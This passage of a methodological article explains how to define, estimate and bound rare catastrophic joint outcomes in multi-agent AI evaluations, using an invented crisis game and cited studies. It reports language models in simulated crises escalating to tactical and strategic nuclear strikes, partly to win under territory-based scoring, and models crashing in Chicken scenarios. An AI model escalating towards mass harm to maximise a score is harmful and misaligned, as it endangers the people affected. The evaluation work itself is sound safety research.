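# Measuring rare catastrophic joint outcomes in multi-agent evaluation

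## What a rare joint catastrophe is, and a small example

Multi-agent evaluation tests AI systems by letting them interact with other agents and recording how the interaction ends. Some failures appear only when two or more systems interact. Most of these are ordinary, such as a deal falling through or a group wasting part of a shared budget. A few are ruinous for everyone involved, as when two sides in a simulated conflict destroy each other. If such an outcome occurs once in several hundred runs, or once in several million, a test of reasonable size may never produce it. Measuring it anyway requires defining the outcome precisely, estimating its probability, and reporting the result in a form others can use.

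### Agents, episodes and welfare

An agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has seen so far to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one complete run of an interaction. At the end of an episode, each agent receives a payoff, a number measuring how well it achieved its own goal.

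The tested agent is the one whose behaviour the evaluator wants to judge. Every other agent in the episode is a co-player, or partner, even if it is the tested agent's enemy. The partner population is the set of co-players an evaluation draws from, together with how frequent each one is. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which presents a suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind, explains that partners matter because a system outside the laboratory meets changes in how others behave as well as in its physical surroundings, such as the weather. At the time, researchers had studied changes in others' behaviour far less. In the suite's later version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), tested agents fill some of the places in a game and co-players they never met in training fill the rest. The main score is the average payoff per tested agent.

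That score leaves out how the partners fared. Social welfare is a single number that covers all the agents in an episode, by default the sum of their payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes two-player scenarios, compares the sum with two alternatives. One is the smaller of the two payoffs. The other is the product of the two players' gains, each measured from that player's worst possible payoff. All three measures gave the same best outcome in 90% of the scenarios, and every disagreement was in Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, both may die. Under the sum, mutual restraint in Chicken often scores no higher than an outcome in which one side gives way, but it scores higher under the other two measures.

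The choice of measure matters differently for very bad outcomes, because the sum of the payoffs can distinguish the ruin of one agent from the ruin of both, while the minimum cannot. Suppose one agent ends with 5 and the other with −500. The minimum is −500, just as it would be if both had ended with −500, but the sum is −495 instead of −1,000.

### One side losing and all sides losing

Joint losses are common and mostly mild. Leibo and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that each try to deliver their own passenger quickly and together cause congestion that slows everyone down. A joint catastrophe is the extreme case, an episode whose outcome is disastrous for all parties by a threshold the evaluator has stated. This definition excludes many outcomes that people would call catastrophic, including conquest, which leaves the conqueror better off.

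An experiment in Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, shows how much difference this makes. Pairs of language models played a game in which each could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. In the basic version, 65% of 80 games ended in an attack. Only about half of those attacks were mutual; in the rest, one agent attacked while the other did nothing. An evaluator who counted every game that ended in an attack would therefore report roughly twice the rate of one who counted only mutual attacks. The experiment cannot settle whether the mutual attacks were catastrophes, because the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values. Mutual attack ranked one place above the worst outcome, which was to do nothing and be attacked. An evaluator can use this ranking to sort episodes into kinds, but not to compute welfare or determine how bad the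 bad episodes were.

An evaluation can also miss a joint loss if it records the wrong numbers. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three language models. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a rule for random accidents raised a model's lesser choice to the maximum. The rules included an ending for mutual destruction, which applied if both sides launched everything in the same turn. But Payne scored the games by territory, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and every game had a winner. The two sides' territorial scores therefore add up to the same total after an all-out exchange as after a border skirmish. Agapiou and colleagues had the same problem in a milder setting. They could not use the total payoff of all players as a score across their whole suite, because it is always zero in zero-sum games.

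Testing agents one at a time does not solve the problem, since the danger may lie in a particular combination. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies such collective failures, which nobody can predict from any single agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the forms these failures take. Mutual destruction in a crisis is a conflict failure, but miscoordination can be just as ruinous to a group without any hostility.

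*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of miscoordination that simple arithmetic explains. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining savings with a fixed probability. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, almost always by paying exactly 2 per round. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group missed the target in 19 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, which leaves the pool at 118 if the other five pay exactly 2 per round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to pay slightly more than their share, still reached the target with Qwen3-235B as a member.

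Gemini's flawless record among copies of itself was therefore a poor guide to how it would do in mixed groups. Knowing that Qwen3-235B drops out at the end would not have been enough either, since some groups can still reach the target when it does. Missing the target also does not always lead to catastrophe. The probability of disaster was 10%, 50% or 90% depending on the game, so some groups that missed would have kept their savings. Nor are these failures rare, at 19 in 30. *GT-HarmBench* also reports frequent failures, with 15 models failing to choose the socially best action in 39% of cases. Thirty games are enough to detect failures this frequent, but detection becomes difficult when the partner that causes them is rare and usually does no harm.

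### The crisis game

A small invented example has both features. The tested agent and one partner face each other in a crisis. In an ordinary episode, the crisis passes and each agent receives 5, for a welfare of 10. Otherwise, the agents destroy each other and each receives −500, for a welfare of −1,000. These are the only two outcomes, so neither agent can win at the other's expense.

The evaluator draws a partner at random for each episode. One partner in twenty is "hair-trigger", meaning it is quick to treat an ambiguous move as the start of an attack. Mutual destruction occurs in 4% of episodes against hair-trigger partners and in none against the others.

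| Partner | Share of population | Episodes ending in mutual destruction | Expected number in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair-trigger | 5% | 4% | 20 out of 500 |
| All others | 95% | 0% | 0 out of 9,500 |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.2% | 20 out of 10,000 |

The catastrophe rate is the probability that an episode drawn from a stated population ends in a joint catastrophe. Here it is the share of each kind of partner times the rate against that kind, added up:

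0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.002, or 0.2%, which is one episode in 500.

Mean welfare follows from the same figure:

0.998 × 10 + 0.002 × (−1,000) = 9.98 − 2.00 = 7.98.

Mean welfare alone does not show what kind of risk a game carries. The crisis game has a mean of 7.98 and a catastrophe in one of every 500 episodes. The mean would be the same without any catastrophes if every episode ended with a welfare of 7.98, or if 20.2% of episodes ended in a harmless stalemate worth 0 and the rest in the usual 10.

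The 0.2% rate depends on both the tested agent and the partner population. If hair-trigger partners make up one in five of the population, the same agent's rate is 0.8%, and without them it is zero. The rules of the encounter also matter. Chupilkin found that letting the two models exchange public messages lowered the share of games ending in an attack from 65% to 42.5%, and that adding a third agent raised it to 81.3%.

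The crisis game's catastrophe rate rises in strict proportion to the share of hair-trigger partners, because each episode contains only one partner. This makes the rate easier to extrapolate than in many real settings, where larger groups can behave differently. *WolfSociety* (2026) studies a simulated financial society whose members talk over a social network and trade in a shared market. Collapse was rare when harmful agents made up a small fraction of the society, but it became much more frequent as that fraction rose through a narrow range. This happened at every society size studied. An evaluator who measured the collapse rate at a low fraction and scaled it up in proportion could badly misjudge the effect of adding a few more harmful agents.

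The example is also artificial because the 5% and the 4% were set in advance. In a real evaluation nobody knows either figure beforehand, and often nobody knows that hair-trigger partners exist. Setting the figures is useful because we then know the right answer and can check how close a method comes to it and how many episodes the method needs.

### Estimating the tail and reporting it

The evaluator therefore has to estimate the tail and then report it with figures that show what the mean leaves out. The tail is the thin end of the distribution of outcomes, where the catastrophes lie, and tests hardly ever reach it.

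Four methods serve mainly for estimating:

- Plain sampling: run ordinary episodes and count the catastrophes.
- Importance sampling: run dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then weight the results back.
- Multilevel splitting: treat the rare event as a chain of likelier steps through rising levels of severity, and multiply the probabilities of the steps.
- Extrapolation from near misses: fit a curve to the worst outcomes in the test and extend it to outcomes that are worse still.

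Three more bear on what to report:

- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the mean outcome in the worst fraction of episodes, for instance the worst 1%.
- Worst score over held-out partners: the result against the most damaging of a set of co-players that the tested agent never met in training.
- Search for an adversarial co-player: use optimisation to find the partner that makes the outcome as bad as possible.

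The last of these serves a different purpose from the four estimation methods, though the two are easily confused. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate problems. A single episode of mutual destruction is enough to prove that the tested agent can reach that outcome, but not to estimate how often it happens in the population at large, particularly if the evaluator went looking for it.

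Uesato and colleagues studied single agents, a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid body. Most of the estimation methods also come from outside multi-agent research, from tests of single agents, cars in traffic and language models. But Uesato and colleagues' formulation can be extended to interacting agents. Each test run draws some starting conditions X, and Z is all the other randomness in the run. An indicator c(X, Z) equals 1 if the run ends in catastrophe and 0 if it does not, and the probability of failure is the indicator's expected value, p = E[c(X, Z)]. To apply this to the crisis game, we only need to include the partner's identity in X. Then p is the catastrophe rate, 0.002.

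This step requires the partners' policies to stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and machine learning, states that one may treat the other agents as part of the environment while their policies are frozen, but that the equivalence fails once they are learning at the same time. A partner with a frozen policy can still respond to what happens within an episode, since a policy can be a rule for responding. But if the partners revise their policies between episodes, as they might after deployment, p changes while the evaluator is trying to measure it.

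## Deciding what counts as a catastrophe and which encounters are sampled

In the crisis game, every episode ends in one of two ways and the mix of partners is fixed, so a catastrophe rate of 0.2% is unambiguous. In real evaluations, someone has to decide before the first run which outcomes count as the catastrophe and which encounters the probability refers to. Either decision can change the reported rate severalfold, even when the tested agent stays the same.

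### Where to draw the line

An evaluator can set the threshold on total welfare, so that an episode counts as a catastrophe if the payoffs add up to a given figure or less. Alternatively, the threshold can apply to every party's payoff, so that an episode counts only if even the best-off agent fared terribly. Each rule can count episodes that the other excludes. Suppose there are two agents, and the threshold is −450 for the total and −200 for each party. Payoffs of −500 and 0 count only under the first rule, while payoffs of −210 and −210 count only under the second.

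| Payoffs | Total | Total at −450 or below? | Both parties at −200 or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 and −500 | −1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 and −500 | −495 | Yes | No |
| −210 and −210 | −420 | No | Yes |

The second row is a conquest, in which one side loses everything and the other comes out slightly ahead. In the third row, both sides meet the stated standard of disaster, yet the total stays above its threshold. Raising that threshold to −400 would make the third row count as a catastrophe, because two payoffs of −200 or less always add up to −400 or less. No threshold on the total can exclude every conquest, since a large enough loss on one side can pull the total below it. The total therefore suits an evaluator who cares how much harm occurs, whoever bears it. A joint catastrophe has to be disastrous for all parties, so the threshold should apply to each party's payoff.

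Both rules can misclassify episodes in large groups. If a hundred agents lose 5 each, the total is −500, so a threshold of −450 would count a mild shared loss as a catastrophe. Under the rule for every party, one survivor among a hundred is enough to stop the episode from counting. A rule such as "at least 95 of the 100 agents at −200 or below" avoids both problems but adds another number to justify.

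Adding up the agents' payoffs also assumes that they share a common scale. To test how much their welfare scores depended on this, Cobben and colleagues randomly redrew the payoffs of each scenario 1,000 times, keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes. In Chicken, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of the redraws. The crash, where neither driver swerves, remains each player's worst outcome in every redraw, so an evaluator can identify it from the ranking alone. But every game has a worst outcome, so somebody still has to judge whether it is a disaster from what it involves.

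The third option is to ignore payoffs and define the catastrophe physically, for example as a fish stock falling below the level from which it can recover, or as the destruction of both capitals. Such an event is easy to check and means the same thing whatever the agents' goals, but it may not match the harm. In the common-pool game of Huynh and colleagues, "pool below target" and "savings wiped out" are different events with different rates, so evaluators have to report which one they counted.

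### Yes-or-no events and severity scores

A catastrophe rate counts a yes-or-no event, and this wastes most of what happens in a test. If 200 episodes contain no catastrophe, the record is the same row of zeros for an agent that never came near one and for an agent that repeatedly stopped a step short. A severity score keeps the difference. It gives each episode a number S for how close it came to the catastrophe, or how bad it was. The event is then the top end of the score:

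c = 1 if S ≥ s*, and c = 0 otherwise,

where s* is the level at which the evaluator says the catastrophe has occurred. The probability to be reported is still that of c = 1. The score adds information about the episodes in which c = 0.

The crisis game as described has only two outcomes, so it has no near misses. To identify near misses, the evaluator would have to record something that happens during the game, such as the highest alert level either side reached.

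A score helps only if higher values mean a worse outcome or a closer call. The scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* carry severity ratings from 1 to 10, but GPT-5.1 assigned them while writing the scenarios, and the researchers did not validate them against an outside standard. The ratings also measure the stakes of a scenario rather than what the players do in it, so a scenario rated 10 keeps that rating even if both players cooperate. The ratings can therefore describe a dataset, but they cannot serve as S.

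### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne's nuclear crisis games have a built-in severity score and several possible definitions of a catastrophe, so they show how much the choice of definition matters. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. One side led a state with better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other led a state with larger conventional forces. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

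On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, so both could escalate in the belief that the other was about to back down.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven ran from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and the last ten were nuclear. The models received only a description of each option, not its value, which ranged from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

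| Level reached | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each single-model column covers that model's 14 appearances, counting the game against its own copy twice. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

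The 14% in the bottom row is three of the 21 games. Payne counts three occasions of strategic nuclear war, two by GPT-5.2 and one by Gemini, but does not state how many games they occurred in. The scenarios, turns and sides given for each occasion suggest three different games, all with deadlines. With so few games, these percentages are all very uncertain.

An evaluator could take a catastrophe rate of 95%, 76% or 14% from the same table, depending on which event counts as a catastrophe. The paper reports no case of mutual destruction, which the game defines as both sides launching everything in the same turn. It is also easy to confuse events involving at least one side with events involving both. Panda and Reddie (2026), in their commentary on the paper, *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, give 95% as the share of games in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling.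 In the original paper, 95% is the share in which both sides did, and at least one side did in every game.

How an episode ends also limits what an evaluator can observe. A game stopped as soon as one side's territorial lead reached 5 points, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks came on the last turn of their games, so the opponent, Gemini each time, had no turn left to retaliate. A simulation meant to measure mutual destruction would have to continue until the opponent has had a chance to respond.

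The ladder is flawed as a severity score, which affects the middle rows. Threats to destroy cities are at 850 and 950, while a campaign of actual nuclear strikes is at 725, so a side that threatens scores higher than one that has already fired. If the "450 or more" row counts every action at or above that value, as its label suggests, it may also include games with grave threats and no detonation. The spacing of the values is also hard to interpret. Moving from all-out conventional war to the first nuclear signal adds 25 points, while moving from one strategic threat to a more urgent one adds 100. Counting how many games reached a given rung is safe enough if the order is right, but averaging the values would also require justifying the spacing.

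### Chosen and accidental catastrophes

When a model took an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation's accident rule could move that action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

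Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents. In one, the model had chosen a final nuclear warning, at 950, and the accident moved it up one rung. In the other, it had chosen the campaign of tactical strikes, at 725, and the accident moved it up three rungs, the largest possible jump, to the top. Strategic nuclear war therefore occurred in three of the 21 games, but a model chose it in only one, when Gemini attacked. These two rates are easy to confuse. Four of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, although the main text is clear that it chose lower rungs.

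One reason to count chosen and accidental catastrophes separately is that a simulation's designer sets its accident probability, which may be quite different from the real one. Suppose the crisis game is expected to produce 20 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes, 5 chosen by the agents and 15 caused by accidents. If accidents are a third as common in deployment as in the simulator, the expected number falls to 5 + 5 = 10, and the rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. If they are three times as common, the number rises to 5 + 45 = 50, and the rate to 0.5%. An evaluator who recorded only the total of 20 could not make either correction.

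Even when accidental wars are counted separately, the agent is partly responsible for them, because an accident can reach the top of Payne's ladder only from the three rungs just below it, and the agent decides whether to move that high. This makes Claude's clean record look less reassuring. Claude reached exactly 850, two rungs from the top, ten times. If all ten moves were deliberate, and if jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely (the paper does not give the proportions), each move had a 3% to 10% chance of turning into all-out war. Over ten such moves, the chance of at least one war is between 29% and 65%. Claude never chose the top rung, but it was also partly lucky not to end up there, so an evaluator should log the intended action as well as the one that took effect.

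### The objection that the rules reward escalation

Another objection to the results is that the models were only playing to win. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a newsletter piece, relays this objection from chatbots its author consulted, but Payne's rules are better evidence for it. On each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided the winner. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but the rules imposed no penalty for the destruction itself. Some of the scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders read that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. GPT-5.2 evidently understood how to win, since its reasoning before the strikes at 725 described territory as "the only victory metric".

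The levels in the table seem to be a poor guide to how often these models would start a nuclear war under rules that penalized everyone for it. Cobben and colleagues provide some indirect support. In their scenarios, both models cooperated 77% of the time in Chicken, where mutual aggression is the worst outcome for each side, but only 47% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. They suggest that the catastrophic payoff in Chicken deters models that otherwise defect.

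The objection applies less to the comparison between models, because all three played under the same scoring rules and only Gemini chose all-out war. The rules alone also cannot explain why GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, where escalation won territory just as it did in the other games.

### Which encounters the rate refers to

Once the event is settled, its probability still depends on what the evaluator samples. The reference distribution is the stated mix of partners, scenarios, prompts and random seeds to which a reported probability refers. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws.) Grouping encounters by kind of partner k and scenario s, the catastrophe rate is

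p = Σ q(k, s) × r(k, s),

summed over all combinations. Here q(k, s) is the share of encounters that pair partner k with scenario s, and r(k, s) is the catastrophe rate in those encounters, averaged over prompts and seeds. The behaviour of the agents enters through r. The evaluator picks q.

To see the effect of q, suppose that some crises in the crisis game have a deadline. Suppose also that hair-trigger partners are still 5% of the population, and that when the tested agent meets one, 7% of crises with a deadline and 1% of crises without one end in mutual destruction.

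| Encounters sampled | Calculation | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis has a deadline | 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Half have a deadline, whoever the partner is | 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.07) | 0.2% |
| Half have a deadline, including every crisis with a hair-trigger partner | 0.05 × 0.07 | 0.35% |
| Every crisis has a deadline | 0.05 × 0.07 | 0.35% |

The second row is the original game. The third row has the same shares of hair-trigger partners and deadlines, but its rate is nearly twice as high because the two now coincide. The evaluator therefore has to say how partners and scenarios are paired, as well as list them.

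The effect of scenarios is just as large in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and 100% of its games with one. Its overall rate was 64% because it played six games without a deadline and eight with one. If nine in ten crises had no deadline, the same two rates would give an overall rate of 25%. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini more often in games with deadlines, so the difference cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

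Cobben and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of partners affects measured outcomes. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the socially best outcome in 88% of scenarios when it played a copy of itself, and in 67% on average when it played the other 14 models. Players in this benchmark never learn who their opponent is, so the researchers could compute the mixed pairings by recombining answers they already had. Claude's own choices were therefore identical in both cases, and the whole 21-point drop comes from its partners. Across the 15 models, those that did best with their own copies lost the most when paired with other models. These are rates of good outcomes, not catastrophes, but catastrophe rates would be calculated from pairings in the same way.

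Prompts can directly change the rate of a catastrophic outcome. In the same benchmark, six models crashed into each other in 6% of Chicken scenarios. Two additions to the prompt were meant to make the outcome safer, but crashes rose to 26% with a message that the other player intended to swerve and to 38% with a description of a binding contract to do so. Each player, told that the other would swerve, often drove straight on.

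The random seed can change the outcome even when everything else stays fixed. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on 278 scenarios, and 92% of the runs matched the most common outcome for their model and scenario. The other 8% differed because of random variation in the models' answers. This variation barely changes an average, but a rare catastrophe may occur only in those uncommon runs, and a single run per scenario would usually miss it. In Payne's tournament, a different random draw of accidents could have resulted in one all-out war instead of three, or in several more.

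When the reported rate is meant to describe deployment, q should be a forecast of the encounters the agent will have there. Often nobody has such a forecast, but the evaluator can instead report r(k, s) for each combination so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Why a share of bad choices is not a catastrophe rate

Most published multi-agent evaluations measure something other than catastrophic outcomes. One literature search found 32 papers that test several language-model agents together. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together effectively. About half covered conflict, mostly through economic games and party games, and 5 covered collusion. Few were built around a recognised danger from AI: three covered persuasion, one autonomy and one AI research. The search drew mainly on the first 500 results from Google Scholar, so these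 counts are a rough guide to the field.

*GT-HarmBench* is closer to the subject, since its scenarios include military escalation and failures of critical infrastructure. Each scenario consists of two short stories, one from each player's point of view. A model reads each story and picks one of two actions, and the two picks together determine one of four outcomes. The models' 39% failure rate still should not be read as a probability of catastrophe.

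Many of the failures are harmless by design. Only the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, which make up 869 of the 1,535 scenarios, have an outcome that the researchers regard as harmful. In the other four games, a failure means that the players missed a better result. Even in Chicken, most failures are not crashes. On average, both players swerved in 77% of scenarios and exactly one did in 13%. The remaining 10% or so were crashes or unusable answers.

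The weights are also arbitrary with respect to risk. Every scenario counts once, so each game's weight depends on how many of its scenarios passed an automatic filter. The filter kept 98% of the candidate scenarios for Chicken and 65% of those for Stag Hunt, a game about whether to trust a partner with a risky joint project. These percentages are unrelated to how often such situations arise. The reference distribution over which the 39% is averaged is a collection of texts.

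Finally, nothing happens after the choice. The model advises a fictional decision-maker once, and the consequences are a sentence in the story. Getting from there to a catastrophe rate would take at least three factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(the situation arises) × P(both sides choose badly, given the situation) × P(disaster, given those choices).

The benchmark estimates the middle factor for the situations it describes. In one scenario, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. If both speed up, they live with a constant risk of misfires and miscalculation. The scenario doesn't give the size of that risk, so the results don't provide a probability of war even if a model picks "accelerate" in every run.

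## Counting catastrophes in ordinary test runs

The simplest way to estimate a catastrophe rate is to run n episodes from the reference distribution, count the k that end in catastrophe, and report k/n. This method, plain Monte Carlo sampling, requires no severity score or knowledge of what causes the catastrophes, and its estimates are right on average. But when catastrophes are rare, a test of ordinary size usually gives k = 0. In the crisis game, the agent's true catastrophe rate is 0.2%, so a test of 80 episodes, each with a new partner, has an 85% chance of producing no catastrophes and therefore an estimate of zero.

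### What a clean record rules out

A clean record does rule out high rates. If the rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Medical statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have seen no cases of a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

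For 80 episodes, the size of Chupilkin's basic experiment, the bound is 3.7%. An agent that ended one crisis in 27 in mutual destruction would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. The 95% confidence level means that the procedure sets the bound too low in at most 5% of tests, not that this agent's rate has a 95% probability of being below 3.7%. That probability would also depend on which rates seemed plausible beforehand, and 80 clean episodes should barely change that judgment. An agent with a rate of 0.2% is 92% as likely to produce them as an agent with a rate of 0.1%.

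Lowering the bound to 0.2% takes 1,497 episodes without a catastrophe. An agent whose true rate is 0.2% would complete that many without one only 5% of the time, and even an agent ten times safer would have at least one catastrophe about a quarter of the time. If one catastrophe occurs, the same bound requires about 2,400 episodes in total. The evaluator has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because the error rate is no longer 5% if the test is extended until the bound looks good enough.

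Estimating a rate takes far more episodes than bounding it. The standard error of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting this to 10% of p gives n = 100(1 − p)/p, or 49,900 episodes for the crisis game. A test of that size contains about 100 catastrophes on average, and roughly two-thirds of such tests give an estimate within 10% of the true rate. Getting within 10% in 95% of tests would take about 192,000 episodes per test.

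| Catastrophe rate | Clean episodes needed to bound it | Episodes needed for a standard error of 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 49,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 999,900 |

Whether this many runs is practical depends on the length of each episode. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents operate networks, uses the rule of three to set its number of runs. It needs a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions to claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time, which is manageable for short tasks. But in Payne's tournament, the models wrote about 780,000 words over 21 games. At that rate, 1,500 games would produce about 56 million words, and 50,000 games would produce nearly 2 billion.

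Uesato and colleagues had the same problem with a single agent in a simulator that needed little compute. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so they needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than they had used to train it. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. Under plain sampling, 36 of them never failed, so there was no way to rank those 36. The same arithmetic applies to interacting agents, as long as the episodes are independent.

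### When a few catastrophes occur

For a small nonzero count k, the standard tool is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its lower limit is the catastrophe rate at which the chance of seeing k or more catastrophes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 2.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to a published test of the language model Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, a ninefold range.

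The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly here. After zero catastrophes the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and the agent looks perfectly safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. That threshold is too low for rare catastrophes, since 1,600 episodes without one still produce a zero-width interval. The formula is reliable only when the test includes a reasonable number of catastrophes, regardless of how many episodes are run.

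Strategic nuclear war occurred in three of Payne's 21 games, a rate with an exact interval of 3% to 36%. A model chose the war in only one of those three games, and counting that game alone gives an interval of 0.1% to 24%. Mutual destruction never occurred, and the zero-event upper bound on its rate is 13%.

These calculations assume that the games were independent draws from a single population of crises, but they were not. Payne fixed the pairings, picked the scenarios, always made the same state the aggressor, and set the accident probabilities. All three wars came from the five games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a deadline, and none came from the other 16 games. Singling out a group after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but a tournament with a different share of those games could easily have produced a very different rate. Payne considers 21 games enough to identify major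 patterns, but not for robust statistical confidence in every finding. Even a range of 3% to 36% is too precise as an estimate for crises in general.

### Repeated episodes with the same partner

In the crisis game, the evaluator draws a new partner for every episode. If setting up partners takes a lot of work, an evaluator may instead draw a few and run many episodes with each. Suppose the evaluator runs 1,600 episodes, 80 with each of 20 randomly drawn partners. These episodes are not independent, because a catastrophe in one shows that the partner is hair-trigger, which raises the chance of catastrophe in each of that partner's other episodes from 0.2% to 4%.

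The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between partners. A randomly drawn partner has a catastrophe rate of 4% with probability 0.05 and a rate of zero otherwise, so:

Variance between partners = 0.05 × 0.04² − 0.002² = 0.000076

Variance of a single episode's outcome = 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.001996

ρ = 0.000076 / 0.001996 ≈ 0.038

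The design effect is the factor by which repeating episodes with the same partner inflates the variance of the estimated rate. With m episodes per partner, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which here is 1 + 79 × 0.038, or about 4. The 1,600 episodes therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 400 independent ones would. The standard error is 0.22 percentage points, slightly more than the estimated rate.

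Even a correlation of 0.038 can matter, because its effect grows with the number of episodes per partner. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports similar effects in ordinary language-model tests, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. On one reading test, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, which implies a design effect of about nine. These were tests of single models, but the calculation is the same with partners in place of passages.

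The evaluator may also draw no hair-trigger partner. The chance of that is 0.95^20, or 36%, and then no number of extra episodes with the same partners will produce a catastrophe. Including the few tests in which a hair-trigger partner takes part but does no harm, 37% of these tests have a clean record, compared with 4% if the 1,600 episodes were independent. An evaluator who assumed independence would respond to a clean record by reporting a rate below 0.19%, when the true rate is 0.2%. The reported bound would be too low in 37% of tests, rather than the intended maximum of 5%.

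Replacing 1,600 with the effective sample of 400 raises the bound to about 0.75%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough correction, because the exact interval assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the dependence instead. But if a test records no catastrophes, we can't estimate ρ from it. We know that ρ is 0.038 here only because we set the rates in the example.

The cautious alternative is to count partners instead of episodes. Twenty partners without a catastrophe give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The bound holds however much partners differ, even if every episode with some partners ends in catastrophe. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, obtains the same 13.9% from zero false alarms over 20 physical components, and gives no guarantee for kinds of component outside the sample.

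The same 1,600 clean episodes can therefore support very different claims:

| Where the partners came from | 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| A new random partner for every episode | 0.19% |
| 20 partners who make up the whole population in equal shares, 80 episodes each | 0.19% |
| 20 random partners, 80 episodes each, with ρ known to be 0.038 | About 0.75% |
| 20 random partners, 80 episodes each, with nothing known about how partners differ | 13.9% |

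In the second row, the agent will meet only the partners it was tested with, but the evaluator should still pool the episodes before calculating the bound. Bounding each partner's rate separately gives 3.7% for every partner, so the average is also 3.7%, about 20 times the pooled bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way.

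### More partners or more episodes

With J randomly drawn partners and m episodes each, the variance of the estimated rate is

(B + W/m) / J,

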